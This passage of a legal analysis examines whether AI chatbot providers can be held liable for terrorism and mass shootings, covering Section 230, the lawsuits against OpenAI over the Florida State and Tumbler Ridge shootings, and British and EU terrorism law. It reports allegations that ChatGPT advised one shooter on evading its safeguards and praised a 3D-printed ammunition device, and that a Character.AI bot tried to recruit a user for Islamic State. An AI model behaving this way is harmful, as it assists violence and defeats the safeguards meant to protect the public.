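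A ruling about LiveRamp, which compiles and sells profiles of individuals, supports the same conclusion. The court held that LiveRamp was the content provider of these "dossiers" because it was at least partly responsible for creating them. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, criticises the court for also saying that a company loses protection if it "shapes" content. The criticism is reasonable, since a newsfeed shapes content too. The narrower reasoning about creating a dossier still fits a chatbot that writes one answer from a hundred web pages.

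Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect AI output. Courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a statute decades later, but his view makes it harder to argue that Congress intended to protect it.

Defenders of broader protection emphasise the user's role, since a model writes only when prompted and a determined user can get it to produce text that its developers tried to prevent. Jess Miers, a lawyer, told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "co-creators", a status that existing law does not clearly provide for.

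The user's role could be decisive in some cases. If a man dictates a threat and tells the model to repeat it exactly, he is the author. But if he asks where to attack a convoy, the model supplies the answer. Calling the user and the model co-creators would not help the provider under Section 230's present wording, because even partial responsibility for the content removes the protection. Miers's point about safeguards works better as an argument that the company was not culpable, and under *Taamneh* the victims would have to prove culpability anyway.

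A provider may also find it awkward to combine Section 230 with a First Amendment defence. If it argues that the output is its own protected speech, the victims will say it has admitted that no one else provided the information. It can partly avoid this by relying instead on its users' right to receive information.

### Apps, agents and open weights

When one company builds an app on another's model, the app's developer has a somewhat stronger claim to Section 230 protection. It can argue that the answer came from "another information content provider", the company that runs the model. The argument weakens if the developer wrote hidden instructions telling the model how to answer. The model cannot be the other provider, because the definition covers only a "person or entity".

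AI agents create a different problem for the Section 230 defence, because the statute concerns information and agents also take actions. In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a rule against processing bookings for unlicensed holiday rentals, which the websites could obey without monitoring what hosts posted. Similarly, if an agent books trucks for a designated group, victims of the group's attacks can sue over the bookings, regardless of who wrote the messages that arranged them.

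A company that publishes open weights might not count as an interactive computer service when the model runs on a user's own machine, since the definition refers to access to a server. The parameters are also the company's own work. A website that hosts another developer's model file has a much stronger claim to Section 230 protection, because it distributes information that somebody else provided.

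### What courts have ruled on AI

US courts do not appear to have directly decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. In several cases the issue never arose. Fortune (2025) reported that Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in *Garcia*, a mother's suit over her teenager's suicide. Her product-liability and negligence claims, which *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes, therefore went ahead without that defense.

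Defamation suits have not produced an answer either. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) examines several. OpenAI defeated the radio host Mark Walters in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft went to arbitration, and the activist Robby Starbuck settled with Meta. Google failed in July 2026 to end a separate suit by Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling did not find Google liable.

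The closest rulings concern AI tools on social media. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over Facebook advertisements that promoted Chinese penny stocks as part of a fraud. In March 2026 a federal court in northern California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the advertisements' wording. Goldman notes in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the plaintiffs later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case, the Section 230 defence succeeded because the plaintiffs had concentrated on how Facebook's algorithms spread the advertisements.

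The law firm Crowell & Moring compares *Bouck* with two earlier decisions from the same district. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the court also suggested that a company may lose protection when its AI improves an advertisement. But in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. These results are consistent with the material contribution test, because improving an advertisement changes its content, while moderation determines whether a user's post is shown.

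*Bouck* helps victims of terrorism because a chatbot usually writes much more of an answer than Meta's tool contributed to an advertisement. But it is one trial court's ruling on allegations, and it doesn't bind other judges. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a wider trend of courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company first asks them to dismiss a case. A Munich court has treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *liability*.

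Courts are also narrowing Section 230 in cases that don't involve chatbots. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. Techdirt's *section 230* criticises the decision, arguing that the law's main benefit was ending bad cases early. An AI company that loses an early motion there may now have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps stand trial, before it can appeal. If the company's reviewers discussed a suspicious account, those documents could matter more than the argument about authorship.

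Massachusetts's highest court severely limited the Section 230 defence in that state, and perhaps eliminated it, in an April 2026 decision in a case against Meta, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026). Suits under § 2333 belong in federal court, so the decision would matter mainly to victims who bring state claims, such as negligence. Those claims also don't require the involvement of a designated terrorist group, which makes them attractive after an attack by someone acting alone.

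A provider can also make arguments that don't depend on who wrote its chatbot's answers. In its motion to dismiss the Florida State University case, OpenAI contended that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Bills to exclude AI

In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the Section 230 defence for claims based on a service's use or provision of generative AI. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025. Its wording was broad enough to affect a platform that used AI only to edit or moderate posts, so it might have undone *Ryan* as well as settling whether Section 230 covers chatbots.

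As of mid-2026, Congress had not excluded AI from Section 230. That June, in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, Marcus wrote that he believed a bill he supported had never received a vote. He quoted a forecast from GovTrack, a legislation-tracking site, that gave the bill a 1% chance of becoming law, and thought even that might be optimistic given the technology industry's opposition.

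The White House has pushed in roughly the opposite direction. Its March 2026 framework for AI legislation recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. If enacted by Congress, this recommendation could block many state-law suits over attacks planned with a chatbot's help, but it would not by itself change § 2333, which is federal law.

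Excluding AI from Section 230 would leave providers with other defences. Brannon and Holmes (2024) explain in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the First Amendment might still prevent some claims if Congress repealed the section, though it probably protects less than the section does. In a terrorism suit, *Taamneh* would remain the larger obstacle for plaintiffs.

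## The Florida State and Tumbler Ridge shootings and the claims against OpenAI

Dozens of lawsuits accuse OpenAI of sharing responsibility for two mass shootings, one at Florida State University in April 2025 and one in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped both attackers. Neither attacker was acting for a designated terrorist group, so the plaintiffs and state officials rely on ordinary negligence, product liability, consumer protection and criminal law. No court is known to have found OpenAI liable for either attack.

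### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of the catering company Aramark, and Robert Morales, who coordinated campus dining. Six other people were wounded, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). Phoenix Ikner, a student, pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder. As of May 2026 prosecutors intended to seek the death penalty.

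Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on 10 May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months. It alleges that he uploaded photographs of guns, and that ChatGPT identified the guns and explained how to use them. It also alleges that he asked when the student union was busiest and what kinds of shootings attract publicity, and that he consulted ChatGPT again from his car just before the attack. The complaint argues that the conversations as a whole "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was about to hurt people.

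OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, Brown adds that each question could have had an innocent purpose. According to the complaint itself, Ikner also asked for help with homework, exercise and his hair, and ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist and twice referred him to a suicide prevention hotline. Brown notes that it is unclear whether ChatGPT could recall the earlier conversations when Ikner asked the later questions.

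A question about a shotgun and one about lunchtime crowds would worry few people if they were asked months apart, but almost anyone if they were asked within the same hour. The full logs should show how far apart the questions were.

Joshi faults OpenAI for not building a product that would alert a person to conversations like these. This claim is largely about what the company failed to find out, so it would help little under § 2339B, which requires knowledge. OpenAI cited this lack of knowledge in its defence when it moved to dismiss the case in September 2026, and denied any duty to warn, as Law360 reported. Joshi's October response on the First Amendment is the latest reported filing in her case.

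Others have sued in the same court. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall also named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant in their complaints, each titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*.

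### Florida's criminal investigation

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State shooting. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, explain that the legal theory relies on Florida law, which treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as responsible as the person who commits it. The word "counsels" aptly describes what a chatbot does when it answers questions about weapons.

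Prosecutors would have difficulty proving intent. The law does not treat a model as having a guilty mind, so they would need to find one among the people who built or ran it. Ramsden and Loring think it could be enough that a developer knew criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. That may not be enough in Florida, where the standard jury instruction on principals requires a "conscious intent" that the crime be committed. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. Conscious disregard of a risk would fit a charge such as manslaughter by culpable negligence better than murder.

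Uthmeier subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies and training materials on users' threats, and its policies on reporting possible crimes to the police, from March 2024 to April 2026. Ramsden and Loring compare these materials to the evidence in a New Mexico case, in which a jury found Meta civilly liable after hearing that it had been warned repeatedly about harm to children. Similar documents from OpenAI might prove that it knew its safeguards were weak, but they would be much less likely to prove that it knew about Ikner.

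In late September Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described the criminal charges as only possible.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally killed herself.

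In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI flagged and banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police and decided not to, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She then opened a second account and continued using ChatGPT. After the shooting, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

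OpenAI has acknowledged the ban, the second account and its failure to alert the police. In its apology, the company did not concede that it had a legal duty to call them. Other claims are less certain. Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. It is also unclear from public accounts whether any employee noticed the second account before the attack.

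OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs contend that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI answers that she complained about the new version, said she would switch to another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

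OpenAI can cite these numbers as evidence that its safeguards often worked. But the plaintiffs can cite them too, because 1,800 refusals mean that one user repeatedly asked for things that the company's own system classed as unacceptable. A jury might wonder why so many refusals did not lead to a review or, if they did, what the reviewer concluded.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Victims and their families sued in California, where OpenAI is headquartered. Mediation failed, and witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more suits around the start of September, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in October. The suits allege negligence, and the victims and families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter.

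One of OpenAI's two main arguments for dismissal, made in September, is that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the court agreed, the dispute would move to Canadian courts without a decision on who was at fault.

OpenAI also argues in its motion to dismiss that it had no duty to tell the police. Some reports date the motion to 7 December, but 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that OpenAI had filed it weeks earlier and that only the unredacted version was new.

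On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the quoted conversations sealed. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions for matters such as guidance on making weapons. She also wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", but she has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI was at fault.

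### Is there a duty to warn?

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he planned to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient created a duty to take reasonable care to protect her.

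OpenAI argues that it is not in a therapist's position. The argument is fairly strong, because a therapist is trained to judge how dangerous a patient is and usually knows the patient's name. Even in California the duty has limits. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill an unspecified young child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. If Van Rootselaar described gun violence in June 2025 without indicating a target, *Thompson* would help OpenAI considerably.

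The plaintiffs can argue for a duty of care without the comparison with therapists, because a company can also owe one when its own conduct made the danger worse. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners who found a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing the driver. The station was liable even though it had no special relationship with anyone involved. If ChatGPT coached Van Rootselaar on avoiding its safeguards, OpenAI did more than fail to warn anyone.

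Causation may be as difficult for the plaintiffs as duty. They would have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented the shooting in February 2026. That depends on what the police would have done, and could lawfully have done, in response to a report of violent fantasies.

The two shootings also raise different questions about a provider's duties. Joshi argues that OpenAI should have detected a danger that, by her account, no person was alerted to. At Tumbler Ridge, employees had already discussed the user and had to decide whether to report her. A duty to report is easier to defend in the second case because it does not require a company to search everyone's conversations.

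A duty to detect would affect far more people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. Brown argues that wider reporting would overwhelm the police, lead to dangerous encounters with innocent people and drive users to foreign chatbots whose makers ignore American police. These are predictions, but the arithmetic supports the first one unless trained staff check the alerts before anyone calls the police.

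If a company's duty begins only when an employee reads something, the company could avoid the duty by having employees read less. Courts could respond by asking whether the company's review process was reasonable, a question close to the one Joshi raises about ChatGPT's design. Ramsden and Loring note that courts have been wary of imposing duties that require companies to monitor users pervasively or suppress lawful speech.

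Privacy law is probably not much of an obstacle to reporting a real emergency. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. Where the Act does apply, it allows but does not require a company to give messages to the authorities if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

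### The suits by ten states

State governments have mostly avoided these problems by suing over what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures. That would be an extraordinary order for a county judge, since OpenAI develops its models in California and people use them worldwide.

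Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as being that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The complaints cite help with violence as one of many examples of harm, along with suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

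Oregon followed on 17 November, suing OpenAI in Multnomah County for $2.035 billion. In its announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), the state's justice department accuses OpenAI of endangering children and misleading parents. Oregon also wants stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The October and November suits are at an early stage, and their accusations are unproven.

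A consumer-protection claim suits a state because the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that OpenAI knew who a user was. A state could use the same approach after a terrorist attack. If a provider had advertised that its safeguards kept terrorists from getting help while its own tests showed otherwise, the state could sue over the advertising without proving that any designated group had an account.

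### Why the claims do not use terrorism law

Joshi's claims are negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Brown. Her case is in federal court because she and the defendants are citizens of different states. Negligence requires only that OpenAI was careless, and a design claim concerns the product rather than what any employee knew about Ikner. Both are much easier to allege than knowing support for terrorism.

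The aiding-and-abetting claims over Tumbler Ridge are harder to prove because California generally requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong the defendant assisted. Employees who read about imagined violence in June did not necessarily know of a plan to attack a school the following February. *Taamneh* does not control state-law claims, but OpenAI can still cite it because the Supreme Court drew the test in that case from general principles of aiding and abetting.

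Section 2333(d) is unavailable because no designated group was behind either attack. A direct claim under § 2333(a) would require an act of international terrorism, and the Florida shooting took place on one American campus. The Tumbler Ridge shooting was abroad, but only US nationals and their families can sue under § 2333, and they would also have to show that the attack had an apparent terrorist purpose.

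Section 2339A applies even when no designated terrorist group is involved, but victims cannot sue under it. Its list of crimes also leaves out ordinary murder, the main charge in Florida. The list does cover conspiring in the United States to murder people abroad, but Van Rootselaar apparently acted alone in Canada.

The case of a lone attacker with a bomb could be different, because the list of offenses includes using explosives to destroy property used in interstate commerce. Prosecutors would still have to prove the provider's knowledge or intent.

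None of the claims reported in the Joshi, Tumbler Ridge and state cases relies on the Anti-Terrorism Act, the usual name for the law behind § 2333, and Florida's criminal investigation is based on state law. It is unclear whether anyone has sued or prosecuted an AI provider under the terrorism laws in a less publicised case. Finding out would require a search of federal court dockets, which would still miss any sealed indictment.

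The Tumbler Ridge facts are still a useful comparison for § 2339B. Suppose OpenAI's staff had concluded in June 2025 that a user belonged to ISWAP. Closing the account would have ended the company's support, and § 2339B would not have required the company to call the police as well, whereas the negligence plaintiffs want more from OpenAI than closing an account. But if the same user returned under a new name and an employee recognised him, leaving the new account open could be a crime under § 2339B.

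### Proposals for new liability

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes", in the words of *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026). The plan includes heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for the companies, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

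The wording on intent would matter more than the size of the fines. If prosecutors still had to prove that an employee meant to assist a crime, the law would change little. If the chatbot's answer were enough by itself, a company could be convicted over a conversation that no employee had read, and it would have a strong reason to block lawful questions about guns. Either way, the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would prevent Florida from using a new offence against OpenAI for the 2025 shooting.

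On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. Their main concern was cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, so the shootings were at most part of the reason. Including users is sensible, because a business that deploys an agent often knows more about the agent's task than the company that trained the model.

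A House Democrat released draft legislation on 7 October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A broad version of the bill could matter more to terrorism victims than any change to § 2333, because they might recover damages by proving that a model was unsafe, without showing that a designated group was behind the attack or that the company had knowingly helped it.

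## How Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Israel would treat a provider

A provider with users around the world also has to comply with other countries' terrorism laws. Few of these contain anything as broad as the US ban on knowingly providing a designated group with any service. Most divide help for terrorists into narrower categories, such as funding, weapons training or "facilitation", and a chatbot account fits some of these better than others. Some offences require actual knowledge, while others cover a defendant who was reckless or should have been suspicious.

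Hamas is a useful example because Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Israel have all listed it. Suppose a Hamas office has a paid account with a hosted model and uses it mostly for bookkeeping and translation, but sometimes to ask about rockets.

### Britain's terrorism offences

British law calls designation "proscription". Section 12 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* is headed "Support", but it is much narrower than the American offence. It covers inviting others to support a proscribed organisation, expressing a supportive opinion while reckless about whether it will encourage the audience to support the group, and arranging or addressing certain meetings. The maximum sentence is 14 years. A company that does Hamas's bookkeeping has not invited anyone to support Hamas, so it would not commit this offence even if it knew who the customer was.

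The funding offences are a greater risk. *ECSH22000*, a page of official guidance, lists them as fund-raising, using or possessing money or property for terrorism, involvement in funding arrangements, and money laundering. Someone who provides money or other property commits the fund-raising offence if they know, or have "reasonable cause to suspect", that it may be used for terrorism. The Act treats any use for the benefit of a proscribed organisation as use for terrorism.

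In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), prosecutors accused the parents of a young man in ISIS territory of sending him money. The UK Supreme Court held that the prosecution only had to prove that the information the parents had would have made a reasonable person suspicious, whether or not the parents actually suspected anything.

An AI company's stored conversations could easily make a reasonable reader suspicious, but prosecutors would struggle to show that access to a chatbot is "property". The Act's definition includes intangible property, so they might argue that a subscription gives Hamas a valuable contractual right, but English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it. An ordinary account probably falls outside the funding offences, though a block of prepaid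 credits that Hamas could sell or pass on would be closer to property.

The weapons-training offence, section 54 of the 2000 Act, better describes what a chatbot does. It punishes instruction in making or using firearms, explosives, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. It covers instruction made available to the public as well as to a particular person, and the prosecutor need not prove that the defendant knew anything about the recipient.

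The defendant can instead argue in his defence that he acted wholly for a non-terrorist purpose. The *Terrorism Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* give the armed forces as an example. Once there is some evidence of such a purpose, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. An AI company could easily produce evidence that it sells a general assistant. Its position would be worse if a senior manager knew that a Hamas engineer was asking about warheads and left the account open. Even then, the manager's purpose might have been to keep a customer.

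Section 6 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* covers training in other skills, such as handling noxious substances, and in techniques that could be used in an attack. Here the prosecutor must prove that the trainer knew the recipient intended to use the skills for terrorism. The Act's official commentary explains that Parliament added this offence to implement an international convention, because section 54 covered only part of what the convention required.

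Under section 38B of the 2000 Act, Britain also makes it an offence to keep information from the police, without a reasonable excuse, if a person believes it might help prevent an act of terrorism. A safety reviewer in London who reads a credible plan for a rocket attack therefore already has a duty to warn, like the one the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are asking American courts to recognise.

Large companies used to be hard to convict because prosecutors generally had to show that a director or someone of similar rank had committed the offence. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes a company guilty if a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, at least a substantial part of the company's activities. That probably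 includes the head of a safety department but not a reviewer who reads flagged conversations.

If everything happened abroad, the company is guilty only if the offence would cover its own conduct there. Parliament extended the weapons-training and funding offences to conduct abroad, so an American provider cannot rely on its managers being in California.

Britain also kept the EU's older exemption for companies that store information supplied by their users. The exemption would fit the documents Hamas uploads better than the answers the model writes. Knowingly translating Hamas's letters carries less criminal risk in Britain than in the United States, but a manager responsible for knowingly answering its questions about rockets could face a life sentence.

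### Hall's experiments with extremist chatbots

Jonathan Hall KC, a barrister, was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from May 2019 to November 2026, when Rupert Jones succeeded him, according to the office's website. The reviewer is independent of the government and reports to Parliament on how the terrorism laws are working.

In January 2024 Hall wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* that he had posed as an ordinary member of the public on Character.AI, where users create chatbots for other people to talk to. One bot tried to recruit him and "did not stint in its glorification of Islamic State", as quoted in TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation*.

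Hall concluded that nobody could be prosecuted for the chatbots' output because "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and it was hard to identify a person responsible for the words, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. He called for new laws and described the Online Safety Act, which Parliament had passed months earlier, as "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI".

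His argument is strong for offences that consist of saying something, such as encouraging terrorism. A person who types a pro-ISIS speech has committed the offence, but a bot's creator may have written only a name and a short description. The argument is weaker when a company provides a service, because the company can commit a crime by knowingly keeping a Hamas account open, even though its bot cannot commit one.

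In July 2025, Hall set out his views in more detail in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025). He described a private conversation between a person and a bot as a "closed loop", because nobody publishes anything to another person. However extreme the conversation, it breaks no terrorism law unless the user starts preparing an attack or ends up with instructional material.

He thought releasing a general-purpose model without enough safeguards was "too remote from eventual terrorist harm" to justify criminal liability, and compared such models to knives. He considered existing laws adequate for someone who designs a model to help with attacks, because that person would be preparing terrorist acts and providing training.

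Hall also doubted that a person who misuses a general model has received training, since no other person has trained him. On this view, the company has not provided training either. That is debatable for a hosted model, because the company's computers produce each answer and section 54 covers making instruction available. But courts might well adopt Hall's view, because otherwise any AI company could be treated as providing weapons training.

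### Helping crime without meaning to

Hall identified another possible route, the Serious Crime Act 2007. It punishes acts capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, even if nobody goes on to commit one. Section 44 requires the defendant to intend to help, while section 45 requires only a belief that someone will commit the offence and that the act will help.

Parliament excluded several terrorism offences from section 45, including the training offence in the 2006 Act, but the section still covers weapons training and the offence in section 58 of the 2000 Act, which bans collecting information useful to terrorists. In theory, then, a company could be guilty if it believed that its model would help somebody collect bomb-making instructions. Hall thought such a belief would be difficult to prove unless someone had specially adapted the model.

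That seems too reassuring. Elsewhere in the same report, Hall writes that the creator of a general model may be virtually certain that some of its many users will generate terrorist content. After this year's government tests in the United States, a provider would find it hard to deny believing that some users will also generate attack plans. Its main protection is probably the Serious Crime Act's defence for people who acted reasonably, but Hall admits that a court might have great difficulty applying that defence to a model with many good uses.

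Hall also asked whether a developer who learns of misuse has a duty to prevent it. English law sometimes requires people to deal with a danger they created, as when a man's dropped cigarette starts a fire. Hall found no precedent for extending this to software that produces text, and called such a duty "highly doubtful". But a company that keeps answering a customer it knows to be Hamas is acting, so a prosecutor would not need to rely on its failure to act.

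Hall recommended considering a new offence modelled on the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which bans making or supplying hacking tools. It would apply to a tool's maker, however far removed from the final user. He worried that "terrorist chatbot" would be hard to define, and preferred an offence of making software specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. His proposal deliberately leaves out general-purpose models, so it would do little about Hamas's account.

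### What the government has done since

*The Government Response to the Annual Report*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, acknowledged that terrorism law is difficult to apply to developers in practice. The Home Secretary agreed to include Hall's recommendation in the department's plans for AI legislation, but did not promise a new offence.

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* reports that the new Act created offences aimed at AI generators of intimate images and child sexual abuse material. These offences resemble the tool-based approach that Hall had suggested, but the Act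 does not appear to contain an equivalent for terrorism.

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes online services assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and the regulator Ofcom enforces it. A chatbot is covered if it searches the internet or lets users share content with each other. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) notes that many standalone chatbots are not covered. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a chatbot's answer counts as user-generated content, like any other post, when a user shares it on social media.

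Two ministers called this coverage "uneven" in the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). Section 248 of the 2026 Act now lets the government extend the Online Safety Act by regulation to any AI service. The regulations could address AI-generated terrorism content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include many terrorism offences.

Ministers had until the end of 2026 to give Parliament either draft regulations or a progress report. On 8 December they opened a consultation that runs until 26 January 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation covers agents as well as chatbots. The government plans to lay the regulations before Parliament in 2027.

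These rules could affect providers more than any of the criminal offences. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It would have to prove only that the company had failed to assess or reduce the risk properly, not that anyone there knew about Hamas's account. But the announcement concentrates on child abuse images and suicide, so it is unclear how demanding the terrorism duties will be.

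### The European Union's criminal law

Directive 2017/541 sets minimum rules on terrorism that EU member states write into their own criminal codes. National laws can be stricter. The directive defines a terrorist group by its structure and aims, so a prosecutor does not need to show that the group is on the EU's sanctions list.

Article 4 covers taking part in a terrorist group's activities, including by supplying "information or material resources". The defendant must know that this will contribute to the group's criminal activities. That is harder to prove than in the United States, where the defendant need only know whom it is serving. A provider that knowingly translated Hamas's letters to aid agencies could argue that it did not expect the translations to contribute to any crime. A prosecutor would find it easier to prove the required knowledge in the case of the rockets.

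Article 7 bans instruction in weapons, hazardous substances or other specific methods for the purpose of terrorism, if the instructor knows the recipient intends to use the skills that way. Member states must also punish aiding and abetting. A company that knowingly helped a Hamas instructor write a course on explosives could therefore be liable even if it never dealt with his students.

Under Article 17, a company is responsible if someone in a leading position commits the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allows a subordinate to do so. Failing to check logs would not be enough to make a company responsible, because a person must still have committed the offence, and a model is not a person. Member states can impose non-criminal fines on a company and can even close it down.

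The EU also has a regulation on terrorist content online, Regulation 2021/784, which lets national authorities order a hosting company to remove material within one hour. It applies to material that users have stored on a service and made available to the public, so it does not cover a private conversation with a chatbot. If a Hamas supporter published such a conversation through a public link, the authorities might be able to order the provider to take the page down.

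### The hosting exemption and the Munich ruling

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects companies that host information provided by their users. Unlike Section 230, it can protect a company from criminal liability as well as civil claims. But the protection ends if the company learns of illegal content and does not act quickly to remove it. The model's answers probably don't count as information provided by a user, though the documents that Hamas uploads plainly do.

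A German case supports that reading. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that Google's system had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams.

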